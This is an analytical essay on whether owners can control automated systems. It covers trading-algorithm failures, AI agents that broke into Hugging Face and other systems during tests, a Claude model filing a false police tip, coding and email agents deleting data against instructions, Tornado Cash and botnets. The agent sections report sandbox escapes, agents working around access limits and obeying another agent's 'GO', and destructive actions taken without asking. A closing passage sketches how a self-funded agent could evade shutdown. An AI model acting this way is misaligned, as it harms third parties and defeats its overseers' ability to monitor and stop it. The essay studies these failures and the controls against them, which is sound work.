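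By then Citi had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. Detection took roughly ten of the fourteen minutes, so if the losses built up at a constant rate, about $36 million of them came before detection.

The automatic controls worked fairly well, since Citi sold less than half a percent of the mistaken basket. But Citi was also lucky that the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the whole day. A faster one might have sold far more in the same fourteen minutes.

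Citi's London desk also lacked the most important control, a hard block on the total value of a basket. Its equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, found that such a block would have canceled every order before trading began. Citi installed one in London eleven days after the accident. At the start of the Covid pandemic, Citi had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after a sharp price move, raising the threshold from 5 to 15 percent, and it had not reviewed the change since.

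The FCA fined Citi £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million, partly for breaking its rule on algorithmic trading, according to its *Final Notice* (2024). Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined Citi's German company almost €13 million, according to its *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). That company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024). The two British fines alone exceeded Citi's trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was less than 3 percent of its trading loss. Penalties like Citi's give firms more reason to pay for better controls.

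The wider evidence is mixed. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At many, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's own gateway. Some firms, however, had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in November that the FCA had found failures at banks that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions.

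American firms also still break the market access rule. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes a settlement over controls that were inadequate from November 2021 to April 2026. For most of that time, the firm had no proper system for reviewing traders' decisions to override warnings, and the fine was only $85,000. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that let an exchange set their financial limits, which the rule's requirement of "direct and exclusive control" forbids. Public cases like these probably make the rules look less effective than they are, because orders blocked by a limit seldom make the news.

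### Was Knight merely negligent?

Carelessness might seem to explain the Knight accident without any reference to ownership, since Knight had the right to stop SMARS and the means to build a reliable stop. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the servers or a procedure for reading the emails could have prevented the accident. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies. Even after the market opened, someone could have disconnected the router.

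Knight lacked control because it had been careless. It was to blame for that, but this does not mean it could stop the program once it was running. At 9:35 its staff did not know which program was at fault, had no instructions for cutting one off, and had no limit that would do so automatically.

The objection does rest on a real difference between Knight and Anthropic, which could not have switched off the Pentagon's copies of Claude however careful it was. Knight could have had control with some engineering work, which it could have ordered because it owned the system. Knight's case therefore supports the view that ownership gives people the opportunity to gain control.

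The Knight case gives less reason to think that law can make owners take that opportunity. Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for over a year, but the firm still had no automatic limit on the orders SMARS could send. It had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires, believing that the controls were adequate.

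Trading is also unusually easy to limit. Every order has a price and a quantity, and a firm can route all its orders through one gateway. The actions of an AI agent that writes emails, edits files and runs commands have no such common measure. Its owner can cap its spending or the number of actions it takes, but neither cap distinguishes harmless commands from ruinous ones.

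## Knowledge and obedience: agents that act outside their owner's instructions

Knight Capital's staff saw within minutes that something was wrong, but in July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took nine days to learn that its AI agents had broken into another company. OpenAI owned the models, ran the test they were taking and had staff on call, but it did not know what the agents were doing. That knowledge is one of the five conditions of operational control. Another is that the system obeys or that someone can cut it off. Agents have also disobeyed owners who were watching them closely.

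### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release, and some of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards on its released products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Without being told to, the agents left their isolated test environment and looked for the answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

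Signs of trouble had appeared earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator rights over an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

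Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It announced the incident on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used.

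The next day OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the incident because the agents had also been attacking its research systems, which set off another alert on 19 July. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server name during its own investigation. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

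### Why OpenAI learned so late

OpenAI's first alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In terms of the Knight Capital loss formula, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but made the wrong decision. The staff on call may have found the activity less alarming because it came from a hacking test, where agents are supposed to probe for weaknesses.

A company can also have the relevant facts while the people able to stop a system do not know them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

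OpenAI already used automatic monitors in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The monitors read the chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This supports the view that an owner can usually get the knowledge it needs, since OpenAI had the right to monitor its own tests and the tools to do it. But OpenAI tried the monitors on an incident it already understood, which is easier than catching a new one. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it decide to act. The 27 June alert had reached the right people, and they let the run continue.

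Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them would be in doubt. According to the later technical report, OpenAI was partly aware and had restarted the tests after finding a serious compromise of its own systems.

### Who could stop the agents

Hugging Face, which owned the target, was the first to stop the harm. It had no rights over the agents, but it could shut them out without knowing whose they were by changing its own servers and passwords.

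The agents carried on inside OpenAI's network for most of another week after Hugging Face shut them out. They had also used accounts on other companies' services, which Hugging Face could not protect. If Hugging Face had worked out on 13 July that the agents were OpenAI's, it could have asked OpenAI to stop them, or perhaps gone to court, but it could not have ended any processes on OpenAI's machines.

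OpenAI could stop the models, and it did so without needing anyone's permission once it understood what was happening. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on 19 July. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and later that day OpenAI blocked the test from running at all. By 23 July it had reports that everything using the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. No outsider could have done this so completely. This strongly supports the reply that ownership usually brings control, provided the owner also has access and knows there is something to stop.

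On 28 July, in an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day it found another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family and shut that down too. The checkpoint had seen little use, and OpenAI did not link it to any further harm. But OpenAI had missed it during the company's most intensive search up to then, even though it was on OpenAI's own systems. An owner that possesses every copy of a model may therefore still not know where they all are.

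### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic had similar trouble finding out what its models had done. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error that Anthropic did not know about had connected them to the real internet. These cases are poor examples of disobedience because the instructions were wrong about where Claude was working.

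Anthropic identified three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those, which would have taken a person reading one transcript a minute, day and night, more than 17 years. The search found no other cases as serious. At this scale, an owner can know what its agents did only by relying on another model to read the records.

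The search for milder cases led to a second disclosure on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool with which Claude fetches web pages.

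Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or how often they happened, so outsiders cannot work out how common such behavior is.

In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, claiming that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating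 accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit sending forms.

The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never passed on. The spam marking was the first effective barrier, and it was the target's own, as at Hugging Face.

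Claude did not violate its literal instructions, because nobody had prohibited forms, but any competent employee would have known not to invent evidence about a murder. An owner cannot list every harmful act in advance, so an agent that follows only the letter of its instructions is outside its owner's control in the cases the owner forgot. Anthropic described most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

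### Instructions that did not hold

Businesses and individuals that deploy agents have had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS lost its production database during a task that should not have touched it. The coding agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and, without asking anyone, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page adds that the agent used a broadly scoped token, a digital key that gave it far more access than the task required.

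PocketOS founder Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent listed the safety rules it had broken when he asked it to explain itself. The rules were therefore available to the model in some form, but they did not prevent the deletion. The systems at Railway, PocketOS's host, did not prevent it either. They did not require confirmation, according to Crane's account in Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. PocketOS at first fell back on a three-month-old copy, and it needed Railway to recover the rest from Railway's own off-site backups.

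TechBriefly (2026) reports that Summer Yue explicitly told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she felt confident connecting it to her real one. By her account, the size of that inbox triggered a compaction of the agent's context that lost her instruction, and the agent deleted more than 200 messages.

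Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*. That seems fair, since she could have given the agent access to read messages but not delete them. Instead she relied on an instruction, though her expertise is in making AI systems follow them. IBTimes UK reports that the agent afterwards produced an apology and a promise that "It won't happen again", which gave her no more control than the original instruction had.

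Instructions can also come from someone other than the owner. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its chain of thought that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. Neither agent had legal authority to approve the action, but the first agent followed the message rather than OpenAI's intended limits. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, so OpenAI could not have predicted what one copy would do from the behavior of another.

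### Instructing an agent and cutting it off

An instruction is text, so it works only if it reaches the model in time, stays in its context and changes what the model does. Ending an agent's process, disconnecting it or revoking its credentials cuts it off regardless of how the model would have responded to an instruction. The table lists the main options and what each requires.

| Measure | What it requires | Case |
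|---|---|---|
| Rule given before the task | The model keeps the rule in its record and follows it | Yue's agent lost the rule |
| Order sent during the task | The agent reads the order before acting again, and obeys | Yue's agent carried on |
| Limited credentials | Someone sets the limits beforehand | PocketOS's token allowed deletion |
| Revoked credentials | The owner finds every credential, and the agent cannot get more | OpenAI revoked some on 5 July, but the agents later found others |
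| Ended process | The owner has access to the machine and finds every copy | Yue at her Mac mini; OpenAI from 19 July |
| Block at the target | The target's owner notices | Hugging Face |

Instructions can still help. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's system prompt (the standing instructions) and supporting software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. But if one run in ten would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about a hundred bad runs in every 100,000, so a company operating at that scale would also need a way to cut the agent off.

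Cutting off an agent stops useful work along with the harm, and OpenAI's response delayed its training of new models. This gives owners a reason to wait until they are sure, as the staff did on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should instead pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might well have protected Hugging Face if the monitors had given a day's warning.

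An agent as fast as the one at PocketOS needs a control that can block its actions before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions as acceptable or unacceptable, for agents that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access. The classifier blocks an unacceptable action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. It was changing Claude's training too, but it restricted internet access without waiting for the model to become more obedient.

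A classifier can misjudge what an action means. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it asked commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

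## Immutable smart contracts: whether a thing nobody can control can be owned

OpenAI could shut down its agents because they ran on machines it controlled. Some programs on blockchains have no such operator. A blockchain is a shared public record that thousands of independent computers maintain. An author can put a program on one that nobody, including the author, can change or remove. These programs, called immutable smart contracts, are much simpler than AI models, but they are the clearest existing example of software that nobody can switch off.

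In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that some immutable smart contracts were not property. By the court's reasoning, a thing that nobody can control has no owner, which challenges the claim that title can survive a loss of control.

### How a smart contract runs

A smart contract is a program at a public address on a blockchain. To use one on Ethereum, the blockchain in the court case, a person sends a message to the address and pays a fee, called gas, for the computing. Each computer in the network runs the program on that message and records the same result. The program does nothing between messages, so unlike on Summer Yue's Mac mini, there is no single process to end. The owner of one computer can switch it off or delete its copy of the blockchain, but the others can still run the program.

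Many authors keep some control over their contracts. They can reserve certain commands, such as one that pauses the contract, for whoever holds an administrator key. They can also split the program into two contracts. Users send messages to the first, called a "proxy", which forwards them to the second for processing. The administrator can then change the program by pointing the proxy at a replacement for the second contract.

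Lawyers call a contract with either arrangement "mutable". If an author leaves both out, nobody can add them later. An administrator can also make a mutable contract immutable by permanently giving up the key's powers.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Judge Willett (2024) describes how it works in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. A user pays, say, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) into a pool that accepts only that amount, and receives a password. Later the user uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. An observer with no other clues has a one in five chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit if five people have paid in, and a one in a thousand chance if a thousand have.

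Some people had good reasons to use Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida, one of the users who later sued, donated to Ukraine's war effort through it because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. But North Korea's Lazarus Group, which had stolen nearly $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to launder money.

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers put the first contracts on Ethereum in 2019. At first they could update the pools, but they gave up that ability in 2020, after a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants.

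The ceremony also had a cryptographic purpose. A pool pays out when it receives a mathematical proof that the user knows a valid password, and the proof does not reveal which deposit the password belongs to. The proofs depend on a set of starting numbers, and anyone who knew the secrets behind those numbers could forge proofs and empty the pools. Each participant therefore mixed in a secret and was supposed to destroy it. Forgery became impractical if at least one participant did so. The developers then installed the new numbers and gave up their power to make further updates. Giving up that power ended their control, regardless of how many people had taken part in the ceremony.

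Other parts of Tornado Cash stayed mutable. Holders of its token, TORN, can vote on some of these through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. The DAO has no power over the pools. In May 2023 an attacker used a deceptive proposal to take over the voting and could then seize the TORN that voters had locked up, but not the ether in the pools.

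The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of them immutable. Three months later, OFAC replaced it with a listing that covered 53 addresses. Americans could no longer legally use Tornado Cash's pools, and those with money inside had to apply for a license to withdraw it. Sanctions take effect through people, who obey them or risk punishment, so the pools themselves kept working and North Korea's Lazarus Group could still withdraw its money.

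### The argument in Van Loon

Almeida, Joseph Van Loon and four other users sued the Treasury. They lost in the district court but won in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 26 November 2024. Willett's opinion for the court makes an argument with five steps:

1. The sanctions law allows the President to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.
2. Property must be capable of being owned.
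3. A thing that nobody can control or exclude others from using cannot be owned.
4. Nobody can control the immutable contracts or exclude anyone from them.
5. The contracts are therefore not property, and the sanctions law does not reach them.

The first step comes from the text of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Willett based the second on dictionaries from around that time and on a Supreme Court definition of property as whatever is "susceptible of ownership". The Treasury's brief had used a similar definition.

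The argument depends mostly on the third step. Willett accepted that ownership need not mean total control but wrote that it "at least requires some dominion". He also cited the Supreme Court's view that the right to exclude others is among the most essential parts of property.

He supported the fourth by taking up the district court's comparison of the contracts to a vending machine. The owner of a vending machine can restock, unplug or destroy it, but the developers could do none of these things to the pools, even if they wanted to keep North Korea out.

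The Treasury also argued that the pools were property because its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and a user of an immutable pool deals with nobody. He added that a service involves human effort, whereas the pools are tools that people use in providing one. The Treasury pointed to fees that some TORN holders received, but these came through a separate, mutable contract.

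Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) notes that the case drew new attention to the difference between mutable and immutable contracts. A developer who keeps an administrator key can be ordered to use it, but destroying the key puts the program beyond this sanctions law, an uncomfortable result if the program is dangerous. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" and left it to Congress to change the law.

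The ruling covers fewer systems than its language might suggest. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, so their contracts could still be property. Willett also did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction in some other way.

### The delisting and the developers

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist on 21 March 2025. According to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025), the Treasury said it had reviewed the "novel legal and policy issues" involved. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* describes how the Treasury then argued that the lawsuit was moot. The users still wanted a judgment. MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reports that in April the district judge held that the sanctions had been unlawful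 and barred the government from enforcing them.

The people who built the pools still faced legal trouble after the delisting. OFAC (2025) kept Semenov on its blacklist under the North Korea sanctions when it announced the delisting. A Dutch court had sentenced Pertsev to 64 months in prison for facilitating $1.2 billion in money laundering, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*. In 2026, his appeal lawyer was still publicly disputing the reasoning behind the conviction, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026).

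In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious money laundering and sanctions charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that prosecutors plan to retry him on those charges on 26 April 2027, and that as of August 2026 the judge had not ruled on his request for an acquittal.

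According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), Storm's lawyers argued that he had added safeguards, including geo-blocking, which turns away visitors from certain countries. Such a safeguard can work on a website, which the developers could still change, but it could not have kept anyone out of the pools, because a user can send a message to a pool without going through the website.

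The pools also cannot be repaired. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that a cryptographic system used by Tornado Cash and other privacy apps is vulnerable to attack by today's computers. The foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. A company running an ordinary service could have paused it and installed a fix, but the pools are immutable, so the only remedy is for each depositor to withdraw.

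### Does ownership require the ability to control?

The court's third premise is too strong if taken literally, because owners often keep title to things they cannot control. The steamship *Central America* sank off the Carolinas in 1857 with a large cargo of gold, and it lay well over a mile down, where nobody could reach it for 130 years. After a salvage company reached it, another federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the insurers who had paid for the loss had not abandoned their claim to the gold.

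The Fifth Circuit could reply that someone would eventually be able to raise the gold, whereas nobody will ever control the pools. That reply is harder to make about Pioneer 10, a space probe that NASA launched in 1972 and last heard from in 2003. It is now billions of miles away, and nobody can steer it, switch it off or fetch it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, being in space does not affect who owns it, so the law can evidently recognize an owner of something that nobody can control.

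The United States still has a legal right to Pioneer 10, so anyone who caught the probe would have to give it back. The opinion treats this right to exclude others as if it were the same as the practical ability to do so, although Hohfeld had warned lawyers about that kind of confusion a century earlier. A better argument for the same result is that the developers gave up both the right and the ability. They published the pools for anyone to use, and afterwards no one had a legal claim to keep anybody out. The developers may never have owned the running copies, since those are on computers that belong to thousands of other people.

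On this reading, *Van Loon* fits the view that title can survive without control. The pools have no owner because nobody has rights over them, and the lack of control is only evidence of that. The developers might still own the copyright in the program's text, and Willett agreed that copyright is a kind of property. But copyright would not help them stop a copy that is already running.

The claim that nobody can control the pools is also open to some doubt, because the people who run Ethereum's computers could together adopt new software that changed the pools. They did something similar in 2016, after a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of the network switched to software that let investors recover the money, while a minority refused and continued the old blockchain as Ethereum Classic. The change took about a month to arrange. Immutability therefore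 depends partly on thousands of people continuing not to intervene, and no owner or court can count on persuading them to act in time.

### An owner without keys: Tulip Trading

An English case tested whether an owner who has lost control of a digital asset can make other people restore that control. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, claimed to own bitcoin worth about $4 billion. It said hackers had probably stolen its private keys, the secret codes needed to move the coins. It sued developers who maintain the bitcoin software, arguing that they owed it a duty to change the software so that the company could recover the bitcoin.

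The High Court decided in 2022 that the claim had no real prospect of success, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2023. In *Tulip v Van der Laan*, Lord Justice Birss (2023) defined the issue as whether the developers "may arguably owe" duties to an owner of bitcoin. Cleary Gottlieb's *Cryptoasset Network Software Developers May Owe Fiduciary Duties to Token Holders* (2023) explains that the court held only that such duties were properly arguable. They might include a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that a trustee owes. White & Case quotes Birss's view that this duty could realistically extend to "a duty to act to introduce code" to move an owner's bitcoin to safety.

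The developers denied having that kind of power. They described themselves as a loose and changing group of contributors, and said the people who run the network would probably reject such a change or split the network over it. If they were right, a court could have ordered them to write the code but could not have made it take effect.

Wright had long claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of bitcoin. In March 2024, the High Court ruled in a separate case that he was not, and it later found that he had lied extensively and forged documents. Tulip dropped its claim that year, before any trial, so no court decided who was right. The courts had not established that Tulip owned the coins or that anyone had stolen the keys, so the case is weak evidence about real owners. It is useful mainly because the Court of Appeal saw nothing contradictory in someone owning coins without holding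 the keys. The court treated ownership as a possible reason to make someone else restore control, which is how defenders of ownership say title usually works.

### Control as a legal test

Legislators have also had to decide how far property in digital assets should depend on control. The most detailed answer is Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that most US states have now adopted. It applies to a "controllable electronic record", such as a bitcoin. A person has control of one when the system gives that person

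- the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record;
- the exclusive power to prevent others from doing so;
- the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else;
- a way to show that they have these powers, for example with a cryptographic key.

Two people who must both sign can each count as having exclusive power.

Article 12 does not make whoever has control the owner. A thief who steals a key gets control, but the victim keeps title unless the thief sells the asset to a buyer who pays, obtains control and acts in good faith, without notice of the victim's claim. That buyer takes the asset free of the claim.

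Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law in December 2025, allows a thing to be personal property even if it is neither of the two kinds English law traditionally recognized: things a person can physically possess, and rights a person can enforce only by legal action, such as debts. The Act does not mention control, and it leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify. The Law Commission, the public body whose work led to the Act, suggested that they consider whether a thing is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it prevents use by others. A bitcoin is rivalrous because only one person can spend it, but a Tornado Cash pool is not, since it works better the more people use it.

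| Rule | An immutable pool | A bitcoin whose owner has lost the key to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| *Van Loon* | Not property under the sanctions law | Probably still property, since someone can control it |
| UCC Article 12 | Outside the article, because nobody can exclude others | Still the victim's, until a good-faith buyer obtains control |
| UK 2025 Act | Left to the courts, but probably not property | Can be property; the courts decide who has the better claim |

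All three rules distinguish the pool from the bitcoin, and none of them ends an owner's title just because the owner has lost a key. The difficult case is a destroyed key, which leaves no one able to move the coins. *Van Loon* suggests the coins would stop being property. That seems wrong, because if a future change to the software freed them, their former holder would have a much better claim to them than a stranger.

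### A legal duty to include a way to stop

The European Union has tried to prevent unstoppable contracts in one narrow field. Article 36 of its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus Proposal* lists the article's requirements, which include access controls, archiving of data and code, and a mechanism for safe termination or interruption. They apply to whoever sells an application that uses such contracts or, if there is no seller, to whoever deploys them for others as part of their business.

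A business that must be able to interrupt a contract cannot make it fully immutable. Article 36 therefore requires someone to have operational control before anything goes wrong. This creates a risk, because anyone who steals the key to a stop function can halt a contract that people depend on. Article 36 also doesn't cover contracts in other fields, such as Tornado Cash, and it can't stop an anonymous author from ignoring it.

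The EU may repeal this rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the requirements for smart contracts in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. A draft opinion in the European Parliament (2026) addressed the proposed deletion in June. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reported in July that a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, was still under negotiation. Article 36 remains law until the EU adopts a final text.

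### AI agents that hold their own keys

An AI agent can use a blockchain as easily as a person can, because the network checks only whether a message is signed with the right key. Usually the deployer has a copy of the agent's key and can move the agent's money. But a deployer can have the agent generate a key inside a secure enclave, a part of a chip that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and its collaborators demonstrated such an agent, with its own Ethereum key and social media account.

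The agent would not own the money under present law, since it is not a legal person. It also would not have control under Article 12, which only a person can have. Whoever funded the agent would probably still have title to the money but no way to spend it.

Stopping the agent is easier than recovering the money. A smart contract can run on the blockchain itself because it does very little computing, but a modern AI model does far too much to run there. A fairly small model, with 10 billion weights, needs about 10 billion multiplications and 10 billion additions to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. On Ethereum, a multiplication uses 5 units of gas and an addition uses 3, for a total of 80 billion units. At the end of 2025 the network could process 60 million units every 12 seconds, so a single token would have taken its full capacity for more than four hours, even if reading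 the weights used no gas.

The model therefore has to run on ordinary machines, and their host can switch it off even if the host can't see inside the enclave. If the agent relies on a hosted model, that model's developer can also cut the agent off. The deployer can too, if the design left a way to do so.

An agent with money can make this harder by renting machines from several hosts and keeping a copy of itself on each. Each host could still switch off its copy, but someone would have to find all the hosts and persuade them to do so. The agent could also have put an immutable contract on the blockchain, which would keep working after the last of these machines was switched off. If the only copies of the agent's key were in those enclaves, the money would stay publicly visible at the agent's address, but nobody could move it.

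## Orphaned botnets and ownerless agents: when the operator is gone

An AI agent with its own money and a hidden key would be a new kind of orphaned system, but ordinary malware has been outliving its operators for years. One example is the botnet, a network of computers that an operator has infected with malware and can command remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The operator controls the machines even though thousands of other people legally own them. If the police arrest the operator, or the operator loses a server, the malware may keep running with nobody directing it.

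### How a botnet takes orders

In the simplest design, the malware on each infected computer regularly requests instructions from a command server, at an address its author wrote into the code. The server can reply with an order to copy files, install another program or delete the malware. The operator can control every copy through this one server, but anyone else who takes over its address receives the requests instead. Security researchers call this sinkholing.

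A sinkhole cuts the old operator off from the infected machines that contact it, but it does not necessarily stop the malware. Coreflood, a password-stealing program that US authorities tackled in 2011, kept collecting data if its servers did not respond, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. To halt such a program, whoever runs the sinkhole has to send a command that the malware will accept. Coreflood did not check who sent its commands. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that many newer botnets require proof that a command comes from their controllers. If the operator of such a botnet disappears with the key needed to provide that proof, nobody can order the malware to stop.

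Other botnets are peer-to-peer. Their infected computers pass commands to one another without a central command server, so investigators have no single address to take over, but they can still send the network false directions. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes how the FBI spread new routing information through Kelihos, a botnet of tens of thousands of computers, so that the infected machines would communicate only with an FBI server.

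This is much harder than taking over one address. Sality, another peer-to-peer botnet, lasted 23 years, as Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. The security company CrowdStrike disrupted it in 2026 with a peer-to-peer sinkhole, while US agencies seized internet domains linked to it, according to the Justice Department.

### PlugX and the seven-dollar address

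PlugX is a family of spying programs. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that front companies for China's Ministry of State Security developed it in 2008. In 2020 the hacking group Mustang Panda made it able to spread on USB flash drives. When someone opens an infected drive, a disguised shortcut starts the malware, which copies itself to the computer and then displays the files the person expected to see. It runs again whenever the computer starts and infects other drives that people plug in.

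One widespread version of the PlugX malware contacted a single internet address. On 21 September 2023, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia checked that address, got no answer, and took it over for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that the address then received about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, the researchers logged requests from more than 2.5 million different addresses in over 170 countries.

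That figure almost certainly overstates the number of infected computers. Internet providers often give a home connection a new address, so one computer can appear many times in six months. Only 90,000 to 100,000 addresses connected on a typical day, and the researchers considered PlugX "essentially a small botnet". The daily figure is not exact either, because an office with hundreds of computers may appear as one address.

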